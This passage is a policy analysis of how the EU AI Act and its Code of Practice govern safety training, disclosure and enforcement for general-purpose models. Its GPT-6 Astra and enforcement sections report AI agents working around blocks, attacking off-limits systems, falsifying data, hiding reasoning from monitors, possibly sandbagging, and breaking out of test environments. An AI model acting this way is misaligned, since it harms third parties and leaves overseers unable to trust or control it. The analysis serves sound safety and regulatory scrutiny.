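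The company can measure the overlap by running the 5,000 requests that got past the refusals through the filters. If 2,000 pass, refusal training adds nothing against these requests, and the company has a good argument for leaving it out. If only 100 pass, leaving it out would make dangerous requests succeed 20 times as often. The company should also ask testers to attack both safeguards together, because a fixed set of requests doesn't include attacks designed to defeat this combination.

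A company that wants to add a safeguard will usually gain most from one that fails for different reasons than its existing safeguards. A second filter trained on the same examples may repeat the mistakes of the first. Closing accounts after several blocked requests works differently, since it limits how often an attacker can try. Data filtering also works differently, because it removes harmful material from the training data and so limits what the model can reveal if a request gets past the other safeguards.

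The overlap matters for the safety margin as well. Suppose the company accepts a failure rate of up to 0.5%. If it assumes that the failures are independent, it expects a combined rate of 0.1% and seems to have a comfortable margin. If the failures overlap completely, the real rate is 2%, four times the limit. A company that has not measured the overlap should therefore plan for 2%, which means adding another mitigation or restricting the release. If it measures the overlap and finds that 5% of the requests that get past the model's refusals also pass the filters, the combined rate is 0.25%, which leaves half of the limit as a margin for new attacks and testing errors.

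A risk estimate depends on both how often failures occur and how much harm each one causes. A failure rate that is acceptable for requests to write simple malware could be far too high for requests that might help someone cause a pandemic.

### A model that anyone can download

Suppose the company wants to publish the parameters of the same model. It may omit filters and staged access for the published version, since it can't enforce them on copies that other people run. It could still publish its filters as a tool for others, which is another of the Code's examples. The filters would help honest businesses that build products on the model, but they wouldn't stop anyone who wanted to misuse it.

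Refusal training is also optional here, because the company can't rely on it to make a serious risk acceptable. It discourages casual misuse, but further training easily removes it, and the Code's appendix on sources of systemic risk lists this kind of vulnerability. If the company does use refusal training, it still has to find a stronger measure.

Leaving out data filtering is much harder to justify, because it is one of the few methods that may still work after a model's publication. But O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on small models, so a company that relied on it would need to test its own model with further training and with access to scientific papers and a search engine. Filtering would not be enough if the model became dangerous in those tests.

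The company's remaining option is to withhold the parameters, which can replace training for as long as they stay unpublished. A company could offer the model through an interface for a year, learn how people try to misuse it and then reconsider publication. But because the delay doesn't change the model, if the company never filtered the training data, publication will be as hard to justify after the year as before, unless the risk has changed, for example because better defences have become available.

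Publishing a model for download is also practically irreversible. Measure 4.2 mentions withdrawing or recalling a model, but a company can remove only its own download page, not the copies people already have. It therefore has to allow for new jailbreaks and unexpected abilities in advance, with a wider safety margin than a company that hosts its model and can respond when they appear.

The company might object that anyone can already download a more capable model. That would exempt it from the security mitigations in Commitment 6, since there is little point in protecting a model from theft when a better one is free. Commitment 5 contains no such exemption. The company can argue in its risk assessment that its model adds little to the existing danger, but it can't use that argument to skip the assessment.

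### An agent used inside the company

In the third case, a company's researchers use an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision, to write code and run experiments. Customers have no access to it. The main danger is that it might evade oversight, copy itself elsewhere or tamper with the models it helps to build.

The AI Act may not cover such an agent, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question. The Act applies to general-purpose models once a provider places them on the market, which in ordinary language means offering them to others. But a recital also treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, and the Act defines putting into service to include the provider's "own use in the Union". Pistillo considers this the more persuasive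 argument that the Act covers internal models, because a company usually has to build a model into a system with tools and permissions before the model can do much useful work.

The same recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, limits that exception to models without systemic risk. The company might also try to rely on the Act's exemption for scientific research. Pistillo argues that this exemption covers only systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, not for research aimed at products. An agent that helps build the company's next commercial model would probably not qualify.

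The question matters less if the company plans to sell the model later. Measures 1.2 and 4.2 apply throughout the lifecycle of a covered model, including development before its release, and the Glossary defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors". The measures would therefore cover the months in which staff work with the agent before customers get it. A model that the company never intends to release is a harder case, especially if nobody in the EU uses it or its output.

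If the chapter does apply, the company may omit most safeguards against misuse, including filters and ordinary refusal training, because the main danger is the agent's own behaviour. It should still consider employees who might misuse the agent.

The company would struggle to justify doing nothing about that behaviour. It could train the agent to be honest and to accept correction, but the evidence is mixed on whether such training carries over to realistic tasks. It could instead limit the damage a badly behaved agent could do, for example by denying it access to the internet and to the parameters of other models, having a separate system monitor its actions, and requiring a person to approve important changes. Appendix 4 already requires signatories to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company, for instance by running it in an isolated environment.

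A company may rely on such controls without any special training, but it then has to test them against an agent that is trying to get around them. Training and controls complement each other, since a well-behaved agent tries to get around the controls less often, and good controls limit the harm if the training has failed. As with refusals and filters, the company shouldn't assume that the two fail independently, because an agent capable enough to hide its intentions during training may also be good at deceiving a monitor.

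The market restrictions in Measure 4.2 do not apply to an agent that was never on the market, but the ban on proceeding still applies to its use. The company can therefore restrict what the agent does instead of training it. For example, it could use the agent to fix ordinary software but not to train new models, or stop using it altogether. These restrictions reduce the agent's benefits to the company, which may be tempted to relax them as competitors move faster.

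*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which is often untrue of agents. It also warns that providers' extensive discretion could weaken the constraints on agents. The Code partly addresses the first problem, because a material change in a model's tools or use can require a new assessment. For example, a company that gives its agent internet access after six months can't rely on tests run without it.

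### A model below every risk tier

In the last case, a company has trained a model with enough computation for the Act to presume systemic risk, but tests show that the model reaches none of the company's tiers. If such a model is acceptable without mitigations under the company's Framework, the company may leave out refusal training, data filtering and output filters, because none of them would be "necessary". It may also publish the parameters, since it doesn't need to restrict the model in place of those safeguards.

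However, the company has to be sure that the model is below the tiers. It can't rely on test scores that are low only because the model refused to answer. It must also apply its safety margin, so it may have to treat a model just below a tier as having reached it. This matters most if the company plans to publish the parameters, since others may then make the model more capable. The overall risk must also be acceptable, as must any risk that the company assesses using criteria other than tiers.

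The company should also know why the model is below the tiers. If the model lacks the general ability to do advanced biology, data filtering is unnecessary. If the model is below the tiers because the company filtered the data, the filtering makes the risk acceptable, and the company could not train the next version on unfiltered data and assume that it would also be below them.

Some models of this kind arguably shouldn't be subject to the chapter, because the Act defines systemic risk by reference to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs, in a statement on the final text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, asked the Commission to provide a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption based on computation. They also asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier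 of capabilities. Unless the company successfully contests the presumption, it must still carry out the assessment, even if it ends up needing no safety mitigations.

Once the company has done so and sent the AI Office the Model Report, it can use the model as a "safe reference model" for later ones. A later model qualifies for lighter duties, with external evaluation no longer compulsory, for example, if it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks and the company foresees no new way for it to cause harm. The company must also check that differences between the two models, including in their safety mitigations, don't materially increase the risk. Dropping refusal training could disqualify the later model if the refusals had been keeping users from a dangerous ability, but not if neither model had such an ability.

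## What signatories must disclose and what they have done

A signatory does not need the AI Office's permission to leave out a training method, but it must report which safety mitigations it used. Most of this information goes into the Model Report, which the signatory does not have to publish in full. In the documents they have published so far, companies describe their training in some detail but rarely promise to keep using a particular method.

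### What the AI Office receives

Measure 7.1 of the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to describe in the Model Report how they developed the model, "including its training method and data", and how this differs from the way they developed their other models. The description can be high-level, but a company that trained one model to refuse certain requests and dropped that training for the next would find it hard to leave the change out. Signatories must also describe each version of the model that they sell or use, such as one that refuses less for vetted biologists, and how the versions' mitigations differ.

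Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, a justification that relies on refusals might fail if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests.

Measure 7.3 bears most directly on safety training. It requires signatories to describe "all safety mitigations implemented", how these fulfil Measure 5.1, and their limitations. A signatory therefore can't report its output filters and omit its refusal training. But the duty covers only implemented mitigations, so a signatory that considered data filtering and rejected it doesn't have to mention this under Measure 7.3. The AI Office would have to notice that filtering was missing from the list and ask why.

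The company also reports the results of its evaluations, how it scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples give little information about how often a safeguard fails. If a model gave dangerous help in 5% of tests, five random samples would contain no failure about 77% of the time (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77). The samples are more useful for checking what the company counted as a refusal. The AI Office can also request more samples.

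Another part of the report describes how, over the next six months, the company intends to develop the model further and what new mitigations, if any, it plans for future models. The AI Office may therefore learn of a plan to filter training data before the company carries it out.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The company may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report need only contain the justification under Measure 7.2 and information on material changes in the risk landscape under Measure 7.5. The full description of the training and the mitigations can therefore arrive three weeks after release, which is too late to prevent copies from spreading if anyone can download the model.

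Under Measure 10.1, signatories also keep records that the AI Office can request. These include a detailed description of the safety mitigations, which they must keep for at least ten years after release, and their reasons for choosing the methods they use. The duty to record reasons again concerns methods in use, though a decision to leave out data filtering would arguably count as one of the "key decisions" that signatories must also track. The Code does not define which decisions are key.

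### The model specification

The Model Report must include a specification of how the signatory intends the model to behave. The specification sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise principles and instructions when they conflict, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt. If a signatory uses refusal training, the specification describes the behaviour the training is meant to produce.

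The Code does not set a level of detail for model specifications. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) derives one from the requirement's likely purpose, which is to help the AI Office judge whether a company's mitigations are appropriate. Chan concludes that the specification needs every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. By this standard, a principle that only prohibits helping to build chemical weapons would be too vague, because it leaves open whether the model may give general facts about them. The brief has no legal force, but it uses the purposive interpretation that signatories accept in recital (i).

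Chan also suggests how the AI Office could find gaps. A company that tests its model for flattery evidently has a view on how much the model should flatter people, and its account of how it filtered the training data may reveal other traits it wants the model to have. An earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude had no principles on the model's autonomy, although such principles could affect the risk of loss of control.

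System prompts raise a further problem because one model can have several. xAI's prompt for the Grok 4 chat service included an instruction on handling political questions, but its prompt for business customers who connect to the model directly did not. Chan concludes that signatories must provide the prompts for all their own systems. This matters most when a company uses a system prompt instead of refusal training, because the AI Office needs to know which customers get the model without that prompt.

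A specification describes how the company wants its model to behave, but training can fall short of it. OpenAI once withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the updated model flattered users, contrary to the company's published intentions. To assess the training, the AI Office therefore has to compare the specification with the test results.

### What the public can read

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their mitigations or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

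| Information | Model Report | Records for the AI Office on request | Minimum content of a published summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method and data | High-level description | Not listed separately | Not specified |
| Safety mitigations | All of them, how they meet Measure 5.1, and their limitations | Detailed description | High-level description |
| Refusal topics and system prompt | Yes | Not listed separately | Not specified |
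| Why the risk is acceptable | Detailed justification | Key decisions | High-level results of the risk assessment |
| Why the company chose a method | Only as far as the justification needs it | Yes, if the company relies on the method | Not specified |

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of the exact topics that a filter removed, or of the phrasings that still get past a model's refusals, would help attackers. Learning only that a company filters its data or trains its model to refuse seems less likely to help them.

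### What the published frameworks promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code and also its framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In the section on safety mitigations, OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety mitigations" that take into account how it releases and distributes the model, which is close to the wording of Measure 5.1. The section mentions classifiers, human review and other monitoring as ways to find out whether OpenAI needs to do more, but it names no training method.

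OpenAI is much more specific about security. It lists encryption of model parameters, access that requires approval from several people, staff screening, and isolated environments for running models. The Code's lists are also more specific about security.

OpenAI's summary has three tiers for each of three risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; and loss of control. For instance, a model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The summary does not link the tiers to specific mitigations, although the full Framework must describe the mitigations needed at each tier.

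OpenAI gives no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to this risk "exploratory". It believes monitoring after release suits the risk better than testing before release. But Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI has not met that requirement unless the full Framework contains tiers that are missing from the summary.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the Californian law and "other regulatory requirements". It too sorts models into tiers and describes the company's approach to mitigation. At first it covered weapons, cyber offence, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, so the framework covered all four risks the Code specifies.

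Anthropic keeps its older voluntary policy separate from the Framework that the Code requires. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that Anthropic will use other documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy or differ from it. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, however, it described the required Frameworks as building on this policy. Because the two are separate, Anthropic could drop a training method promised only in the voluntary policy without breaching its Framework, and Measure 1.2 would not prevent this.

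Anthropic has said more about how it trains Claude than about what it would be obliged to do. It aims to make all of Claude's training consistent with Claude's constitution, and promises to be open about cases where Claude's behaviour departs from it. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude’s behaviour*, Claude uses the document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses for training later models.

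Google DeepMind and xAI have also published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) sets the text of Measure 5.1 beside Google DeepMind's framework from September 2025, xAI's from August 2025, and those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies. The list includes Meta, which has not signed the Code, and omits Mistral AI, which has signed it. A public framework therefore doesn't show that a company has signed, and a signatory may have a Framework that only the AI Office has seen.

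METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* for a hypothetical developer, but the document could easily pass for a company's framework because it is in the first person, with phrases such as "our models". The August 2025 version gives training data filtering, staged access and transparent chains of thought as examples of safety mitigations. In the summary of the November version, METR replaced these examples with a general requirement for "sufficient safety mitigations". METR also warned that the document might not comply with the Code and that it did not consider the example state-of-the-art.

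The August draft shows how a company could attach mitigations to a tier. Before the draft's hypothetical developer gives outsiders access to a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, it must check the identity of anyone who wants to use those abilities. OpenAI's public summary contains no comparable rule.

| Company and document | Training methods named | Risk | Undertaking or option |
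|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | None in the section on safety mitigations | All risks covered | Undertakes to use appropriate mitigations but leaves the method open |
| OpenAI, system card for GPT-6 Astra | Refusal training, including practice against automated attacks | Misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons | Describes what OpenAI did for one model |
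| OpenAI, system card for GPT-6 Astra | Training on the company's model specification and penalties for cheating and unauthorised actions | Loss of control | Describes what OpenAI did for one model |
| Anthropic, constitution and statements about it | Training on conversations and rankings based on the constitution | General behaviour | States an aim and current practice |
| Google, documents on Gemini 4 Argon | Does not penalise what the model writes in its reasoning | Loss of control | States current practice |
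| xAI, system prompt for Grok 4 | None, since the prompt gives instructions without training | Cyberattacks, among others | Applies only while xAI uses the prompt |

These statements show that companies currently use refusal training and training on written principles, which is relevant to whether such methods count as best practice. They do not bind any company to use a particular training method for its next model.

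### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accompanied the release of what OpenAI calls its most capable broadly deployed model. A system card is a public document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and made it safe. With the right tools, GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026 even though its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

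OpenAI said that for a large public release, the model's alignment (how far its behaviour fits what the developer intends) is "the main lever" for avoiding harm from misbehaviour, and that "there is no substitute for this." It described monitoring as an additional layer, but still extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all public use in which Astra works with tools.

This reliance on alignment applies to what the model might do on its own. To counter people who misuse the model for cyberattacks, OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and later detection of abuse, although for Astra it invested further in the model's own behaviour.

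According to the system card, OpenAI changed the mix of pretraining data and how it graded Astra during reinforcement learning. It had Astra work through many varied examples to learn to apply the company's model specification. It used an automated attacker to train Astra to resist malicious instructions, and trained it to refuse more when a user has been flagged as high-risk. OpenAI also mentions filtering the training data, but the only purpose it gives is to reduce personal information, not to remove dangerous knowledge or bad tendencies.

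Astra did much better than its predecessor on behavioural tests. The table gives the share of runs in which each model did something wrong.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits system during an extremely hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
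| Causing unintended outcomes in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsifying data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI ran the first four tests, and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research ran the last. OpenAI built the first two after Astra's training ended, so the model could not have been trained on them. OpenAI designed the hacking test after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

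The workplace test also allows a comparison between training and instructions. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Even without the policy, Astra apparently avoided most of the unintended outcomes that the policy prevented for Sol. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference between them to one training method.

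### Why the evidence for alignment is hard to judge

If alignment is the main safeguard, the decision to release Astra depends on how well these tests measure it. Astra's written reasoning is a worse guide to its alignment than Sol's, because Astra tends to write less of it and is better at controlling what it writes. In one set of tests, users told the models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model that can do this could in principle also keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

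OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause the increase by scoring the reasoning directly, as Google once did by accident. It found that the increase coincided with a growing ability to solve problems without writing anything down, but was still looking for the cause.

The loss of visibility affects some of the evidence in Astra's favour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models and used a monitor to identify misbehaviour from their written reasoning. It found 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra. These figures depend on how often each model misbehaves and how much of that the monitor catches. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases but only 37% of Astra's, the true numbers would be almost the same (73 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 91 and 34 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 92).

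The large gap in detection seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because other tests based on Astra's actions also showed an improvement. Monitors given only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, a sensitive monitor with access to everything the model did caught nearly all the attempts. But the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes did not rate these attempts as urgent enough to alert the security team.

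A second difficulty is that Astra often mentions that it may be being tested. Apollo Research found this in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

The UK AI Security Institute got a less favourable result. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of the exercise. Its methods included inventing false identities and making useful contributions to win the trust of project maintainers. When the instructions explicitly forbade internet access, Astra attacked outside projects in only 2 of 500 runs. A clear instruction prevented most of the misbehaviour that training had not removed. Astra often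 wrote that the setting might be simulated, so the institute could not tell how it would act in a real one.

Transformer, a publication on AI, quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, saying he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, disputes several of OpenAI's conclusions and suggests that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

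A signatory may make alignment its main safeguard under the Code, but Measure 7.5 requires its Model Report to cover the loss of legible reasoning. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. Measure 7.2 requires the report to state the conditions under which the justification for release would no longer hold. OpenAI's limit is such a condition, so the AI Office should be able to find out what that limit is.

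It should also learn which tier Astra has reached. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the second tier for loss of control can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitoring of its reasoning. Astra evaded some monitors but not others, so its classification depends on what OpenAI means by "reliably".

### Who decides what is worth disclosing

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, uses the Astra release to criticise the Code. The Code specifies the stages at which providers must disclose something, but providers largely decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Value judgements can then look like technical details. One such judgement is whether to release a model that is harder to monitor. Better science would not settle this, because people can agree on the measurements and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

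In another of Martino Lena's examples, Astra refused to do tasks in tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks. This is the cautious choice, but it has a large effect on the score. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, its score is 70% when refusals count as successes, 40% when they count as failures, and 57% when they are left out.

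Martino Lena argues that the Code does not compel providers to disclose that such choices were decisions. This is more accurate for disclosure to the public than for disclosure to the AI Office. The Model Report to the AI Office must explain how the company scored its evaluations and how it decided to proceed, and the company must keep track of its key decisions. But the report can include a scoring rule as one line in a description of methods, without mentioning the alternatives. A decision to use refusal training rather than data filtering could be reported the same way.

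Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which providers cannot avoid such judgements. For safety training, the list might include whether to filter the data, which topics to refuse, and how much loss of monitorability to accept. Providers would remain free to decide each point as they liked, but would have to state what they decided and on what principle. The AI Office could then see which providers were outliers. Providers could still answer in generalities, but they could no longer skip inconvenient questions.

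GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, concludes that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and communicate them to the AI Office. Their evaluations are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats. Most evaluations also focus on the public version of a model and cover programmes that give trusted users special access less consistently. Those users may get a version with weaker refusals, so results for the public version could understate the risk.

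Two of the report's five priorities are directly relevant to safety training. GovAI recommends that providers report how well their safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse, and that they connect each capability threshold to a named response. The second recommendation would help with documents such as OpenAI's public summary, which defines tiers without stating what happens when a model reaches them. Companies could still choose an access restriction or a filter as the response, but they would have to decide in advance.

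Both criticisms rest mainly on public documents, and the confidential reports may be considerably better. In a full Framework, a company could commit to refusal training at a particular tier, and in a Model Report it could explain why it decided against data filtering or give attack results that would be dangerous to publish. Outsiders can't check this. The Code also doesn't require companies to mark what they have removed from a public summary, so when a summary contains no training method, a reader can't tell whether the company removed it or never promised one.

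## How the Commission can challenge a signatory's choice

A signatory is the first to judge whether its safety mitigations are appropriate, but the Commission can disagree and demand changes. If the company goes to court, the Court of Justice of the European Union decides. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over the rules for general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains, and exercises it through the AI Office.

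The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but it can also influence a company without them. It describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office and a company discuss the company's practices, as a "first tool of choice", and it may use its formal powers where these dialogues are not enough. Some disagreements about safety training may therefore end with a company adding a safeguard before anyone outside hears of the problem.

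### Demanding documents and testing the model

Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to demand the documents a provider has drawn up to comply with its duties, and any further information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can therefore ask whether a company considered filtering its training data and why it decided against it, information that a Model Report may leave out.

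If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. A company can face an investigation of systemic risks even if it cooperates fully with requests for documents.

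How much an evaluation can reveal about safety training depends on the access evaluators get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for the model's parameters, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the company's employees have. With the parameters, evaluators could train a copy on harmful examples and measure how quickly it stops refusing. If employees can use a helpful-only version, the Commission could presumably ask for that too.

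The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests. This helps keep the evaluation confidential and makes it harder for the company to learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider and whether they have had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. The provider whose model is being tested may object to an expert it considers unsuitable. These rules could make experts hard to find, because many organisations that know how to test the largest models already work with the companies that build them.

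### Requesting better mitigations

Article 93 gives the Commission the power to request changes. "Request" sounds voluntary, but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows three kinds of request, each only "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which apply to providers of general-purpose models whether or not the models pose systemic risk
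- mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

The first item does not include Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risk. The Commission therefore has to evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern before it can request better safety mitigations, even if the Model Report has a suspicious gap.

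Read literally, the Article lets the Commission request more easily that a company withdraw its model than that it improve the model's refusals, because it does not expressly require an evaluation before a request for withdrawal. In practice the difference is probably small, because the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary without evidence at least as strong as an evaluation would provide.

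The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a company before making a formal request. If the company offers to implement particular mitigations, the Commission may make that offer binding and close the matter without a request. A training method that a company proposes can therefore become compulsory for it. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can reopen the proceedings if the company breaks its promise or if the risks from the model change significantly.

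### Fines and urgent measures

Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, ignored a measure requested under Article 93, or refused access to its model. Breaking the Code is not a ground for a fine, so if a signatory drops a training method it promised in its Framework, the Commission still has to show that the company infringed the Act, most likely Article 55. But the Commission can fine a company for infringing Article 55 without first evaluating the model or requesting mitigation.

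Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, starting from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, usually up to a total of ten years.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and can then keep a model off the market. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so a company might argue that the Commission could not give itself this power in a regulation meant to settle procedural details.

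### Whether the Commission could require a particular kind of training

Article 93 does not define "mitigation measures", but the phrase is broad enough to cover refusal training and data filtering. The Commission may request that a provider "implement" such measures, which suggests that it can ask for concrete steps and not only a lower level of risk. A company also needs to know what it must do to avoid a fine, and a specific request makes that clearer.

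The strongest counterargument rests on the words "necessary and appropriate" and on proportionality. Refusal training is not necessary if an output filter would reduce the risk just as well. The Commission itself describes the Act as setting "result-oriented requirements" and leaving the technical solutions to standards and codes of practice.

The Article's drafting history does not settle the question. Under a February 2024 version, reproduced in *Power to Request Measures*, the Commission could request providers to "require a provider to implement mitigation measures". Legislators later removed "require a provider to". They were probably just correcting an ungrammatical sentence, though they may have wanted a softer power.

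On the best reading, the Commission can demand that a signatory reduce a risk sufficiently and can name a method that would do so, but it must accept an alternative that works equally well. How much choice this leaves the signatory depends on the case. Suppose an evaluation shows that attackers often get past the filters on a hosted model. The Commission could request refusal training, but the signatory could offer to restrict the model to vetted customers instead. If that made the risk acceptable, the Commission would have no good reason to insist on training.

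If the company wanted to publish the same model's parameters, the Commission could reasonably demand a change to the model itself. But the company could still keep the parameters private, so a request for training would in effect be a condition for publishing them.

Proportionality also affects which training method the Commission could request. Data filtering, unlike refusal training, would require training a new model, which could take months and cost far more than temporarily restricting access. To request it, the Commission would need strong evidence that no lesser measure would be enough. It might find it easier to justify requesting data filtering only for the company's next model.

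No court has ruled on these powers. It is unclear how specific a request may be, and whether the company must prove that its alternative works or the Commission must prove that it doesn't. EU courts usually give the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments, so a well-documented evaluation by the Commission would be hard to overturn. The Court of Justice has more control over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase. If it disagreed with a request for mitigation, it could annul the request but would not normally choose a different mitigation.

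### Signatories and other providers

The Commission has the same powers over signatories and non-signatories, but a signatory whose dangerous model is not trained to refuse has already sent the AI Office a Framework and a Model Report explaining why its other safeguards are enough. The Commission may have no reason to investigate further if that explanation is convincing. If it is weak, or if the company has not done what it promised, the documents give the Commission much of the evidence it needs.

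A company that has not signed the Code has made no promises under it that the Commission could compare with its conduct. But the company has to make its own case for compliance, and the Commission may still judge it against the Code. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), by a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". If so, a company that rejects the Code's approach altogether will have more to explain than one that follows it without signing.

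Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments made in a code of practice. The Article does not specify how much weight these commitments carry or require the Commission to lower the fine. A company that kept its commitments but misjudged a risk would have a better claim to leniency than one that ignored them.

### Enforcement so far

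The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of released models. She did not mention training methods. Some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

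The AI Office has few people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A unit of this size could examine a few models closely but would have to rely on the companies' own tests for most of its information.

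Two incidents in the summer of 2026 then led to more specific questions. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission could demand mitigation and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office sent both companies formal requests because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

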